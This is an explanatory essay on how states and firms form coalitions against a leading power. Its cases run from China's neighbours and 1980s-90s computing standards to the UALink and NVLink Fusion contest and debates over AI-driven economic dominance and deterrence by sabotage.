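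China came close to a bigger success in the Philippines. Rodrigo Duterte, who became president in 2016, set the tribunal's ruling aside and accepted Chinese promises of investment. Much of the money never arrived, and Chinese ships kept harassing Filipino crews. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., gave American forces access to four more bases in 2023 and signed a military access agreement with Japan in 2024. China's offer had drawn an American ally away for a time, but its pressure at sea undid much of that gain.

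### Size or conduct?

These responses may have been reactions to China's growing size or to its behavior. In 1990 Japan's economy was more than eight times as large as China's at market exchange rates, and by 2022 it was less than a quarter as large. If size alone mattered, Japan should have rearmed gradually as China grew. Instead, it made its big decision to rearm four months after Chinese missiles, fired in exercises around Taiwan, landed in waters that Japan claims as its economic zone. Russia's invasion of Ukraine earlier that year had also alarmed the Japanese, so China's behavior was not the only trigger.

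Opinion surveys show the same kind of sudden change. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Australians with an unfavourable view of China rose from 57 percent in 2019 to 81 percent in 2020. China grew little in that time, so its size does not explain the increase. The trade dispute and anger about the pandemic both contributed, and the survey cannot separate their effects.

Savic and Shirkey argue most directly that a rising state's conduct matters. Like Walt, they think power alone does not make states balance. They see little reason for any Southeast Asian state to give up closer economic ties with China if China could irrevocably renounce its territorial ambitions in the South China Sea. Edelstein also points to behaviour. He doubts that Goddard's theory explains the harder American line on China, since some actions may threaten other states' interests however a government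 justifies them. Goddard replies that justifications can matter more than people remember. In her account, Japan's talk of a new order in Asia convinced American leaders that it was an expansionist threat. Its invasion of Manchuria in 1931 did not do so by itself, because they had long accepted that Japan had special interests there.

Robert Ross, a China specialist, found in a 2006 article that capabilities mattered more. South Korea and Taiwan, the places most exposed to Chinese military power, were moving closer to China, while states that the American navy could protect were strengthening their ties with Washington. South Korea and Taiwan have since moved back towards the United States, even though China has become much stronger. This counts against a simple version of his argument, though American protection still helps explain which governments are willing to resist.

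David Kang, who studied East Asia's older, China-centred order, questions whether East Asian states have done much balancing against China. In a 2017 book he showed that military spending as a share of national income in the main East Asian countries had roughly halved since 1990. He reasoned that they would have spent more if they feared China's growth. Adam Liff, a political scientist who works on Japan, had already objected to this kind of measure in 2016, because in a fast-growing economy the military budget can rise a great deal while falling as a share of national income. Liff also thought scholars should count new weapons and closer military cooperation, and by those measures he saw much more balancing. Japan's decision in 2022 makes Kang's position harder to defend, but it still describes much of Southeast Asia fairly well.

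The difference between size and conduct is also less clear than the debate suggests, because growth can make unchanged conduct look more aggressive. Iain Johnston, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, argued in 2013 that commentators had exaggerated how new China's assertiveness was in 2010, except in the South China Sea. Even there, China's claims were decades old. The same claim worries many more people when the world's largest fleet backs it than when a weak navy cannot enforce it.

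China's conduct also cannot explain why countries responded to it so differently. Cambodia has no maritime dispute with China comparable to the Philippines' and depends heavily on Chinese money. Philippine policy changed sharply when Duterte took office and again when he left, which suggests that the views of individual leaders matter too. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asked Southeast Asian officials, academics and businesspeople whether they would choose China or the United States if they had to. A narrow majority chose China in 2024 and the United States in 2025.

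China's conduct seems to explain the timing of the sharpest responses better than its size does, while its size and American protection help determine who responds and how strongly. China could probably have had fewer opponents at its present size if it had kept to its policies of the early 2000s. It would now struggle to regain its neighbours' trust by signing another declaration, because they know what happened after the first one. A step that an expansionist government would hate to take, such as removing the missiles and runways from the Spratly Islands, would be more convincing.

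## Firms that ally against a leading firm

A leading firm can reassure others more easily than a rising state can. It can sign a contract promising its customers steady prices or its rivals access to its patents, and it would owe damages if it broke the contract. The commitment problem is therefore usually milder among firms than among states, though contracts expire and can't cover everything.

Firms also have options that states lack. A firm that is losing its market can merge with a rival, sell itself to the leader, or close and return the remaining money to its owners. A state that did the equivalent would lose its independence, but a firm's shareholders may do quite well. A leading firm can ruin its rivals but can rarely destroy them by force, so the rivals have less to fear from waiting and less reason to take large risks to stop it.

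Customers decide the contest between firms, a role with no close parallel in war. An alliance may have more money and engineers than the leader and still fail if customers prefer the leader's product.

Such alliances most often rely on a shared technical standard, a set of rules that lets products from different makers work together. If the leader owns the standard that everyone uses, it can charge rivals for access or shut them out, and they may respond by writing their own. A firm that did none of the work can usually adopt an open standard, but this free-riding does less harm than in war, because each product that uses the standard makes it more valuable to its other users. A bigger problem is that the allies still compete for the same customers.

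### Landscape theory

In *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993), the American political scientists Robert Axelrod and D. Scott Bennett proposed a theory of alliances that applies to both states and firms. Its only inputs are the size of each actor and how strongly each pair of actors attract or repel each other. Each actor wants to be in the same group as those it gets on with and apart from those it doesn't, and it cares more about large actors.

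Axelrod and Bennett combine these wishes into a single number, the "energy" of a grouping. For every pair of actors in different groups, they multiply together the two actors' sizes and the pair's attraction, which is negative for rivals, then add up the results. Separating rivals lowers the energy and separating friends raises it, so a low energy means that few actors are grouped with rivals or separated from friends.

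Suppose firms A, B and C have sizes 5, 3 and 2, in the same proportions as the 50, 30 and 20 units of power that the three states had in the earlier example. Each pair of firms has an attraction of either plus 1 or minus 1. If A and B are rivals in different groups, they contribute 5 × 3 × −1, or −15.

| Grouping | Energy if all three are rivals | Energy if A and C get on |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 0 | 0 |
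| A against B and C | −25 | −5 |
| B against A and C | −21 | −21 |
| C against A and B | −16 | 4 |

If all three firms are equally hostile to one another, energy is lowest when the two smaller firms unite against the largest, which looks like balancing. But if the largest firm, A, gets on with C, C joins A. In this theory, size only magnifies the relationship two actors already have, which makes the theory closer to Walt's than to Waltz's.

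In the theory, actors change sides one at a time, when it suits them. Each move lowers the energy, so the actors never return to an earlier grouping and eventually reach a lasting one, which no actor wants to leave on its own. If A and C start together in the all-rivals case, C leaves for B, the smaller of its two rivals, and no actor moves again. Axelrod and Bennett compare the process to a ball rolling downhill to the bottom of a valley. A landscape may have several valleys, so the actors may settle in one that is not the deepest, depending on where they began.

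### Two tests of the theory

Axelrod and Bennett first tried to reproduce the two sides of the Second World War in Europe. They measured the size of 17 European states in 1936 from data on population, industry and armed forces, and scored each pair on ethnic conflict, religion, border disputes, type of government and recent wars. They gave these factors equal weight, which kept them from adjusting the weights to fit the known result.

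The 17 states can form two sides in 65,536 ways, and only two of these were stable. The one with the lowest energy put Britain, France, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Greece and Denmark against Germany, Italy and eight others. Axelrod and Bennett counted two of its placements, Poland and Portugal, as errors. Only 154 of the possible groupings, about one in 426, have two or fewer errors. The other stable grouping put the Soviet Union, Greece and Yugoslavia against everyone else.

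This is impressive for so simple a theory, but the chance figure makes the theory look more accurate than it is, because countries did not choose sides independently of one another. The grouping also fits the war only after June 1941, since the Soviet Union cooperated with Germany for almost two years before that. One of the two countries the theory misplaced was Poland, whose invasion started the war.

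The physicist Serge Galam (1998) argued that the model does not produce most of the results Axelrod and Bennett claimed for it, and offered another model based on statistical physics. *Response to Galam's Comment* defended the theory by citing its record of matching real alignments. That does not fully answer Galam, since a theory can match a few cases even if its reasoning is unsound.

Axelrod, Bennett and three colleagues adapted the theory to firms in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (1995). They studied nine computer makers that in 1988 were choosing between two alliances, each promoting its own version of the Unix operating system. In the adapted theory, a firm prefers a large alliance because its standard is more likely to win, but dislikes having rivals in it, especially close ones, such as two makers of specialised workstations.

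Nine firms can divide into two alliances in 256 ways. Again, only two were stable, and one of them placed every firm correctly except IBM, the largest computer company in the world. One random grouping would do as well about 4 percent of the time, and at least one of two random groupings would do so about 8 percent of the time, so this is weaker evidence than the European test. Still, the theory identifies a trade-off that firms face, since the best-placed ally is often also the most dangerous competitor.

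### PC makers against IBM, 1988

IBM's 1981 personal computer became the industry standard because other firms could copy it. In April 1987 IBM introduced a new line with Micro Channel, a redesigned set of slots for the cards that add functions to a computer. Micro Channel was faster, but it did not accept the old cards, and IBM wanted royalties of up to 5 percent of sales from firms that copied it. At that rate Compaq, the leading maker of compatible computers, would have owed about $61 million on its 1987 sales of $1.2 billion, compared with earnings of $136 million that year.

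In September 1988 Compaq and eight other companies, AST Research, Epson, Hewlett-Packard, NEC, Olivetti, Tandy, Wyse and Zenith, announced a rival design called EISA. It was also faster than the old slots, but it accepted the old cards, so customers could keep the ones they had already bought. Intel agreed to make the chips.

The first EISA computers arrived about a year later. No member left, although Tandy and Olivetti hedged by also making Micro Channel machines. Other manufacturers mostly ignored Micro Channel, and IBM itself went on selling some models with the old slots. The nine companies had blocked IBM but did not gain control of the standard themselves. EISA was expensive and sold mainly in servers, while most PCs kept the old slots until Intel's PCI design replaced them in the mid-1990s.

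### Computer makers against AT&T and Sun, 1988

AT&T owned Unix and licensed it to other computer makers. In late 1987 it agreed to develop the next version with Sun Microsystems, a fast-growing workstation maker, and in January 1988 it arranged to buy up to 20 percent of Sun. Other licensees feared that Sun would get each new version first and that AT&T would tighten its terms.

In May 1988, Apollo, Bull, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Nixdorf and Siemens founded the Open Software Foundation and promised about $90 million to develop their own Unix. IBM and Digital were both much larger than Sun, but the founders were alarmed that one competitor might control something they all needed, much as British control of trade had alarmed the armed neutrals.

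AT&T and Sun responded to the Open Software Foundation by setting up their own alliance, Unix International, with many other licensees. The Foundation changed its technical plan partway through and finished its system in late 1990. Of the large founders, only Digital made it the basis of its main Unix product. IBM and Hewlett-Packard kept their own versions, though they used some of the Foundation's other software. Members did not need to defect openly, because they could stay in the alliance without using its main product.

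Acquisitions also reduced the Foundation's seven founding members to five within three years, as Hewlett-Packard bought Apollo in 1989 and Siemens took over Nixdorf in 1990. Neither AT&T nor the Foundation gained control of Unix. AT&T sold its Unix business to Novell in 1993, the year Microsoft released Windows NT, which could run on cheaper machines and threatened firms on both sides. The two Unix alliances merged in 1994. By then Microsoft was a stronger common rival, and the alliances' years of quarrelling had made it easier for Microsoft to win customers.

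### Phone makers against Microsoft, 1998

In the 1990s the makers of personal computers competed fiercely on price while Microsoft, which supplied their software, took much of the profit. Phone makers did not want the same to happen to them. In June 1998 Nokia, Ericsson and the British pocket computer maker Psion founded a joint company, Symbian, to develop Psion's operating system for phones. Motorola joined soon afterwards, and Matsushita, Siemens and Samsung bought shares later.

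For almost a decade, Symbian did what its founders wanted. According to the research firm Gartner, about 64 percent of the smartphones sold in 2007 used it, against 12 percent for Microsoft's software. But Nokia had come to sell most of the phones, and the other owners were paying for software that helped their strongest competitor. Motorola sold its shares in 2003 and released a phone with Microsoft's software the same year. Psion sold its shares in 2004, and in 2008 Nokia agreed to buy the rest of Symbian for €264 million.

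Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and phones with Google's Android system followed in 2008. The alliance had not targeted either company, and its members were slow to match them. Samsung and Sony Ericsson moved to Android. Nokia, the alliance's leading member, chose Microsoft's system for its smartphones in February 2011, although the alliance was meant to keep Microsoft out. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014.

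### Chip makers and their customers against Nvidia

Nvidia is the largest supplier of accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI systems. A large system divides its work among many accelerators, so the links between them matter almost as much as the chips. Nvidia connects its accelerators with NVLink, which few other firms could use. To connect racks of machines, many customers bought InfiniBand equipment from Mellanox, which Nvidia acquired in 2020. A competitor with a good chip but no comparable links could not easily offer a complete system.

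AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft, Meta and others founded the Ultra Ethernet Consortium in July 2023 to adapt Ethernet, the ordinary standard for computer networks, so that it could replace InfiniBand. The consortium published its first specification in June 2025. By then Nvidia had joined and was selling its own Ethernet equipment for AI. The open standard was no great defeat for Nvidia, which could also profit from it.

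A separate group formed to compete with NVLink. Chiappetta's *Tech Heavyweights Join Forces On Open UALink Interconnect For Next-Gen AI Accelerators* reported its launch in May 2024 by AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. The founders planned to connect up to 1,024 accelerators from any maker, using a protocol that AMD had developed for its own chips, and hoped to publish the specification within months. It appeared in April 2025. By then the group had become a formal consortium of more than 85 companies, according to Converge Digest, and Alibaba, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Apple, Astera Labs and Synopsys had joined its board.

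Broadcom was not on the board that the UALink Consortium listed that month. It sells Ethernet switches and would rather customers used those inside AI systems too, so it was always going to be a difficult ally, whatever it thought of Nvidia. It was still promoting Ethernet for this purpose at an industry conference in October 2026 (Broadcom, 2026).

In May 2025 Nvidia opened part of its system through NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other firms connect their processors to Nvidia's equipment using NVLink. Large customers such as AWS, Google and Microsoft were designing their own accelerators, partly to buy fewer of Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek* explains that if Nvidia can't prevent this, it wants those chips to use its links, processors and racks. The programme also appeals to smaller firms that can design a chip but not everything around it.

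Several members of the UALink board joined in or took Nvidia's money.

| UALink board member | Its link to Nvidia |
|---|---|
| Astera Labs | An early partner in NVLink Fusion |
| Intel | Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in it, and Intel will make processors that connect through NVLink |
| Synopsys | Sold Nvidia a $2 billion stake in 2025 |
| AWS | Said in December 2025 that it would support NVLink Fusion in a future accelerator |
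| Apple | Reportedly considering NVLink Fusion for servers due in 2029 |

Schilling's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion* lists Intel and Astera Labs among the programme's partners, and El Financiero's *De un 'taquero' a una científica* (2026) reports the Synopsys stake. The Apple plan is the least certain, because Tom's Hardware's *Apple eyes Nvidia NVLink* attributes it to a report in The Information that neither company has confirmed.

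This looks like a successful wedge strategy that relies on offers. None of these firms had to leave the consortium, so the result is closest to Crawford's disalignment. Some may also be joining Nvidia for gain, as Schweller's jackals do. But it is hard to tell whether any of them has reduced its work on UALink. Astera Labs sells connections to everyone, so it gains from having two customers instead of one, and it was among the firms that publicly backed UALink 2.0 in the UALink Consortium's *Statement of Support for the UALink 2.0 Specification* (2026).

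### UALink and NVLink Fusion in November 2026

The consortium released version 2.0 in April 2026, before equipment built to version 1.0 was on sale. Kurtis Bowman of AMD, who chairs the consortium's board, expected the first chips to reach laboratories in the second half of 2026 and go on sale in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Интерконнект UALink дорос до версии 2.0*. He conceded that neither version would fully compete with Nvidia's links, but hoped that version 3.0, about a year later, would match them. *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects* called the effort "largely theoretical" and noted that data centres already use Nvidia's NVLink widely.

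Rather than wait for the consortium's switches, AMD designed its first Helios systems, which combine many accelerators in one rack, to send UALink traffic over Ethernet. Shilov reported this in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (2026) and thought Ethernet might limit their performance. ASCII.jp's *NVLink追撃の現実解「UALoE」* (2026) suggests that the same connections on AMD's chips can probably switch between UALink over Ethernet and UALink itself. If so, AMD can sell systems now and adopt the consortium's equipment later. But the longer Ethernet works well enough, the less need there will be for alternatives, which would suit Broadcom.

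Nvidia kept recruiting partners. It put $3.5 billion into bonds issued by MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, which will build custom accelerators around NVLink Fusion. The chip maker d-Matrix adopted the technology in September (Holloway, *d-Matrix to use Nvidia NVLink Fusion tech in AI servers*, 2026). On 9 November the South Korean chip designer Rebellions and the telephone company SK Telecom agreed to connect Rebellions' chips to Nvidia's in SK Telecom's data centres (The Korea Times, *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI*, 2026). Three days later Nvidia's board removed Jensen Huang, its founder and chief executive, and temporarily put the finance chief, Colette Kress, in charge. The effect on Nvidia's partners is still unknown.

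Much of NVLink Fusion has also only been promised. Schilling expects the Rebellions systems in 2028, and the agreement with SK Telecom is only a memorandum of understanding. But NVLink already works on a large scale with Nvidia's own chips, so a new partner can inspect the system it is joining, while a firm that chooses UALink relies on equipment that others have yet to finish.

The largest customers have avoided committing to either side. In March 2026 Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI joined AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia in a group that will define common optical cables and components for links inside AI systems. Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Broadcom, and Nvidia join hyperscalers to define optical scale-up interconnect* describes the group as led by customers and notes that both UALink and NVLink could run over the shared equipment. This gives buyers some protection against dependence on one supplier without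 having to defeat Nvidia. It also gives reason to expect less from UALink, since customers that can reduce their costs this way have less need for the coalition to win.

### What separated the cases

Two of the older coalitions, behind EISA and Symbian, kept their target from controlling the market. The Open Software Foundation helped keep AT&T and Sun from controlling Unix but failed to establish its own version. The table compares all four coalitions on features that might explain these different outcomes.

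| Coalition | What it started from | Time from launch to first products | Did members depend on the target? | Result against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EISA | The slots already in most PCs | About 1 year | Very little | Blocked it |
| Open Software Foundation | Existing versions of Unix | About 2.5 years | Yes, for Unix licences | Stalemate |
| Symbian | Psion's operating system | About 2.5 years | Very little | Blocked it for a decade |
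| UALink | AMD's protocol | About 3 years, if chips go on sale in 2027 | Yes, many buy Nvidia's chips or sell to it | Undecided |

Dependence on the target fits the pattern better than speed does. Speed alone can't explain it, because Symbian took about as long as the Foundation. Compaq and Nokia could resist without risking something they needed, whereas a cloud company that buys many Nvidia chips has a reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia. The product also had to suit buyers. EISA let them keep their old cards, while IBM's design required new ones. IBM's choice of an incompatible design may explain that result just as well as anything its rivals did.

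Members also found it easier to stay when the joint work was limited. The EISA firms had to agree on a slot and could then compete on everything else. Symbian's owners had to develop a whole operating system together, year after year, and Nokia benefited more than the rest. UALink is more like EISA because its members need to agree only on how chips communicate.

In both cases where the coalition blocked its target, outsiders made the lasting gains. Intel's PCI replaced EISA, and Apple and Google overtook Symbian. Newcomers played a similar part in European history, but there they restored the balance of power, whereas in these markets they became the new leaders.

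Four selected cases can't show how often such coalitions succeed. All four were large enough to attract attention, and rivals who discussed an alliance and gave up seldom announced it. All four also come from computing and phones, where products must work together, so they are weak evidence about industries in which a firm can resist the leader simply by cutting its prices.

Larger studies address narrower questions. *Why are some coalitions more successful than others in setting standards?* (M'Chirgui, Chanel and Calcei, 2010) covers the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD, two successors to the DVD. It examines why some firms joined both camps and what makes a coalition succeed, testing the effects of network size, experience, and the mix of cooperation and competition among members. Blu-ray won in 2008, soon after Warner Bros., a film studio that had supported both formats, announced that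 it would release films only on Blu-ray. A firm that hedges can therefore decide a contest late, which matters for UALink because several of its members are hedging now.

The management scholar Javier Gimeno studied how airlines responded to their rivals' alliances in *Competition Within and Between Networks* (2004). An airline could seek an alliance with its rival's partner or build a competing alliance with someone else. It was more likely to build a competing one when the rival and its partner had tailored their operations closely to each other, which made the partner harder to share. Gimeno was not studying alliances against a market leader, but his finding fits IBM and Nvidia fairly well. IBM made its new design costly to share, and nine competitors united against it within 18 months. Nvidia has made its links easier to share, on its own terms, which gives each rival an alternative to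 relying on the coalition.

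## Countries that fall behind in AI

A country that leads in AI faces a harder choice about sharing its technology than Nvidia does, because other countries may need that technology to avoid falling behind. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asked what could happen if such a country tried to keep its lead.

Davidson was looking for a peaceful route to a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. A country could gain one by building weapons that nobody can resist. Davidson thought it might also do so just by growing its economy until all others were tiny by comparison. He calls his conclusions tentative.

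### Growth that speeds up with size

Economies have recently grown at a roughly steady rate, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same.

Davidson thinks this could change after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which in his argument includes robots that can do physical work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, whose output could be used to build still more, so growth would keep getting faster. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

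He illustrates the idea with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is elapsed time and k is a constant. Under this formula, a country's growth rate is always k times its current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. As an invented example, suppose two economies that do not trade with each other start with 60 and 40 units of output, and k is 0.0005. At first they grow by 3 and 2 percent a year.

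| Years elapsed | Leader's output | The other economy's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula can't hold for long, since it gives the leader infinite output four months after the last row. But Davidson's argument only requires growth to become very fast, with output doubling every couple of years, before it levels off.

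Trade changes which economy counts as the largest. Countries that trade heavily grow together, so Davidson treats a trading bloc as one economy. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If every country got AGI at the same time and the rest of the world traded freely, the other 75 percent would form a bloc three times as large, and the United States would fall behind. If that 75 percent were instead split equally among five countries that did not trade, the United States would pull far ahead. By the time it had grown from 25 units to 1,000, each of the others would have grown from 15 to only about 36.

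A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Below that level, ordinary trade among the other countries could have the same effect as a counter-coalition, even if none of them saw it as resistance.

Davidson thinks a leader in AI could produce more than half of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1 percent to 8, and a similar gain would take the United States to about 70 percent. But Britain's gain took four centuries and started from a small share, so it is weak evidence that a country could go from a quarter to more than two-thirds. Davidson's other candidate, the United States and its allies together, is more plausible because they already produce more than half.

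No country can make everything it needs, and advanced computer chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson imagines that if the leader suddenly stopped trading, every country's output might fall to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and an economy that doubled every year or faster might not take long to recover.

### Copying the leader's technology

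One objection Davidson found fairly convincing is that the leader has to discover new technology, while other countries can copy it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods.

Preventing this would be very difficult. American firms would compete to sell their AI abroad, and anyone who bought a new robot could take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI to show German workers how to build robots with German machines, which would leave the robots in Germany. The American government could ban such sales, but it would give up a lot of money. Davidson thinks it would make the effort only in unusual circumstances, such as after a coup by a small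 group that wanted to dominate the world, or as part of an alliance against authoritarian countries.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, disagreed in the comments. He argued that people copy at human speed, while a leader whose AI does the research might progress 100 times as fast as normal. Spying would also become harder, because few or no humans would know the secrets.

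Suppose AI lets the leading country make 100 years' worth of normal progress each year, and engineers in a country that is behind need two years to take a new product apart and learn to make it. The leader makes 200 years' worth of progress in that time, so the copy is useless. But if the engineers have AI as good as the leader's, they might finish 100 times as fast, in about a week, and end up only two years' worth of normal progress behind.

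Davidson had assumed that both sides would have similar AI, whereas Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader would. They then discussed a case in which China was six months behind the United States and other countries could use Chinese AI. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead would be enough, since at 100 times the normal speed it would be like a 50-year lead in military technology.

Davidson conceded that copying might well be too slow during the fastest period of AI progress. But he thought this period could end while countries were still building factories and robots, which would give the countries that were behind time to get equally good AI and catch up. He also thought firms with rare skills, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, could wait six months and do business with the leader's rival instead. Kokotajlo replied that a leader with superhuman AI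 could buy such a firm, steal its data or poach its suppliers.

Much of the dispute is about how quickly robots and factories can multiply. Kokotajlo thinks a leader could own more than half of the world's useful machinery within months, but Davidson doubts it. No economy has ever worked this way, so the question can't be settled by looking at past growth. Davidson's reasoning seems more likely to hold if the leader's firms can sell abroad, while Kokotajlo's seems more likely to hold if one government or company controls the best AI and keeps it at home.

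### How other countries might resist

Davidson set aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, and Kokotajlo's claim assumes they would not attack it or cut off its trade. The history of rising powers suggests they might do either, depending on how the leader grew.

Great powers have seldom united against a state that grew mainly through trade and industry. But the leader Davidson describes would probably have to withhold its technology to outgrow the others, because free trade would spread it. Refusing to share tends to end other powers' tolerance, and the leader would start to resemble the protectionist naval power that Crowe thought would have caused much more alarm than Britain did.

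Other countries would also find it hard to stay united, since each could gain by trading with the leader while the rest refused. In the example of a leader with 25 units and five others with 15 each, the leader's bloc would have 55 of the 100 units if only two of the others changed sides. The leader's bloc would then start to pull ahead instead of falling behind.

The two countries that changed sides could later be excluded themselves. Davidson imagines 51 people out of 100 excluding the other 49, after which 26 of the 51 could exclude the remaining 25. In the example, the two countries would start with 30 of their bloc's 55 units, so the leader could not outgrow them as long as they stuck together. If the leader's share later passed half, it could exclude them. Walt made this argument earlier against joining a dominant power, and Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold such a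 bloc together.

Nuclear weapons limit what the leader could do with a larger economy. In a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of America's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He expects this to remain true even against a country with AGI. For example, a state could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and it could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities in advance if the rival built a perfect missile shield.

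If Fearon is right, a country could outgrow the rest of the world without gaining a decisive strategic advantage over states with nuclear weapons. His argument is less reassuring for the many countries that lack them, several of which rely on the United States to protect them. But Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, argues in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. If they think a rival's AI is about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they may attack even if they are wrong.

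### Sabotage as deterrence

A country that fears being left behind could try to stop the leader without waiting for allies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side starts a nuclear war because the other could destroy it in return.

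In this account, the clearest sign of a bid for dominance would be fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors with little human help. Rivals could respond first with spying and covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and finally with strikes on data centres or wider hostilities. Knowing this, both sides would have a reason to hold back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement as one of several possible futures and suggests it may be the default.

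This is a form of preventive action that one capable state can take alone, so it avoids the problem of coalitions forming too late. Other countries would benefit without risking retaliation, so small ones would probably leave it to China or the United States.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments keep such a standoff stable by building data centres away from cities, agreeing on inspections and explaining in advance how they would escalate. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that the danger of sabotage would exist even without their proposal, which is meant to make that danger more predictable. They regard sabotage as self-defence because it would preserve some balance of power.

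### Would the threat work?

Rivals would first have to notice that a bid for dominance had begun. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips and data centres are easier to count than new algorithms, which may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Governments could also see a bid for dominance where there was none. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, the United States might wrongly conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, and attack.

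Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence. They also note that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. This is a good answer for existing data centres, but it would matter less if developers learned to train advanced AI across many small sites.

The threat also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails on several points. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so a country could advance in small steps without ever crossing an obvious line. Sabotage might also provoke retaliation. A 2018 American policy document suggested the United States might answer a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance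 to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without defining exactly what would trigger it. The United States has never defined exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down its power grid. They also argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. However, shutting down a power grid gains a country little in peacetime, while an AI project might bring it lasting safety from every rival, so countries are much more tempted to test a threat against AI projects.

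An attack might also fail. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment around 2010. The worm probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In exercises in which people played the American and Chinese governments, the two sides often sabotaged each other. This slowed AI development, but the MIRI researcher had not yet seen sabotage stop it.

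These doubts make one another worse. Suppose a rival expects to lose 100 units if the leader achieves dominance, and 20 from retaliation if it attacks. If an attack is certain to work, the rival should attack when the chance that the leader's project will lead to dominance is above 20 percent. If an attack works half the time, that chance has to be above 40 percent, and if it works a quarter of the time, above 80 percent. A government that can barely tell what the leader is doing will rarely be 80 percent sure. A leader that protects its data centres can therefore make attacks less likely without hiding anything.

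Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a country that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as if it were sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the country to spend money on protection and steer it towards less risky research. This is plausible, but it means sabotage alone may only slow a determined leader. MIRI thinks the threat would need to include attacks on targets other than AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

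The remaining difficulty is time. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader could make decades' worth of progress in six months. Arnold fears that a breakthrough could come before rivals understood what was happening, while Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If they are right, one state would have time to act, but a coalition might not. MIRI would set the threshold for action much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the large concentrations of them needed for training. That would give rivals more warning, but it would also mean threatening force over activities that governments now regard as normal business.

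Other proposals are meant to make falling behind less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry and other systems more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, wants the United States and China to combine resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience could ease the commitment problem, because a country that expects to survive its rival's jump in power has less reason to attack beforehand. But it is hard to convince leaders that their country would survive a technology nobody has seen yet.

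### Export controls and supply-chain groups

Governments have so far relied mostly on trade policy. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms make much of that equipment, tightened their own rules in 2023. These measures look like balancing against a rising China, but they also fit Davidson's view that a leader, as the United States is in AI, would have to limit the spread of technology to outgrow the rest.

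American policy has not followed that aim consistently. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip, if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Davidson had predicted that firms' desire to sell would make technology hard to contain, and in this case the government also had a financial interest in the sales.

China has mostly balanced by building up its own strength. In 2024 it created a third state fund for its chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. It can still threaten to restrict rare-earth exports. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which could attract countries that resent American control of the technology. Joining would not necessarily make a country China's ally, since it could use Chinese models or attend Chinese meetings and still buy American chips.

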